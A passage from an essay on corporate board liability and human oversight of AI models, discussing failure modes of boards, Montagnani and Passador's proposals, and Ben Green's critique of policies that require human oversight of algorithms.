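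They distinguish several ways a board can fail. A board that lacks the required documents or risk management commits procedural neglect. Even with complete documents, it commits epistemic abdication if its directors accept the supplier's assurances, misunderstand how the system learns or ignore the uncertainty of its outputs. The most serious failure is structural complicity, where the board knowingly tolerates a system whose risks it could have foreseen and reduced. In each case, directors may be liable for omissions, such as not asking whether anyone can override the model.

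Montagnani and Passador share the worry about lost authority but don't conclude that the substitutes are useless. They argue that directors abdicate when they fail to question a system's design, limits and consequences, and that directors can ask about those without knowing why one forecast is €650 million. Their suggestions include AI committees, regular reports to the board and directors with technical knowledge. These are also procedures, and a committee can approve a supplier's slides as mechanically as a full board can. A court would have to look at what the committee asked and whether the answers ever changed anything.

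The American researcher Ben Green makes a more radical objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by public authorities. He argues that the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Besides failing to catch errors, he argues, the policies make flawed algorithms acceptable, because an authority can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the last word. That official then takes the blame for the mistakes of a system that others chose.

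His objection also applies to proposals to restore a full plausibility check. If directors review explanations as poorly as many participants in the experiments did, a board with an explainable model could claim to be in control when it is not. Fresz and colleagues would answer that a real check needs explanations that match the model, but those explanations would still have to help directors find mistakes.

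Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the institution. Before an authority uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should be able to review these justifications, and the authority should need democratic approval. A private company has no electorate, but its supervisory board could demand the same evidence before the management board relies on a model. A lender could produce this evidence by testing whether its loan officers catch planted errors, but a board planning its only share offering could not. Under Green's standard, that board could not cite the directors' review as a safeguard. It would have to justify relying on the model with other evidence, such as the supplier's record and what investors told the banks.
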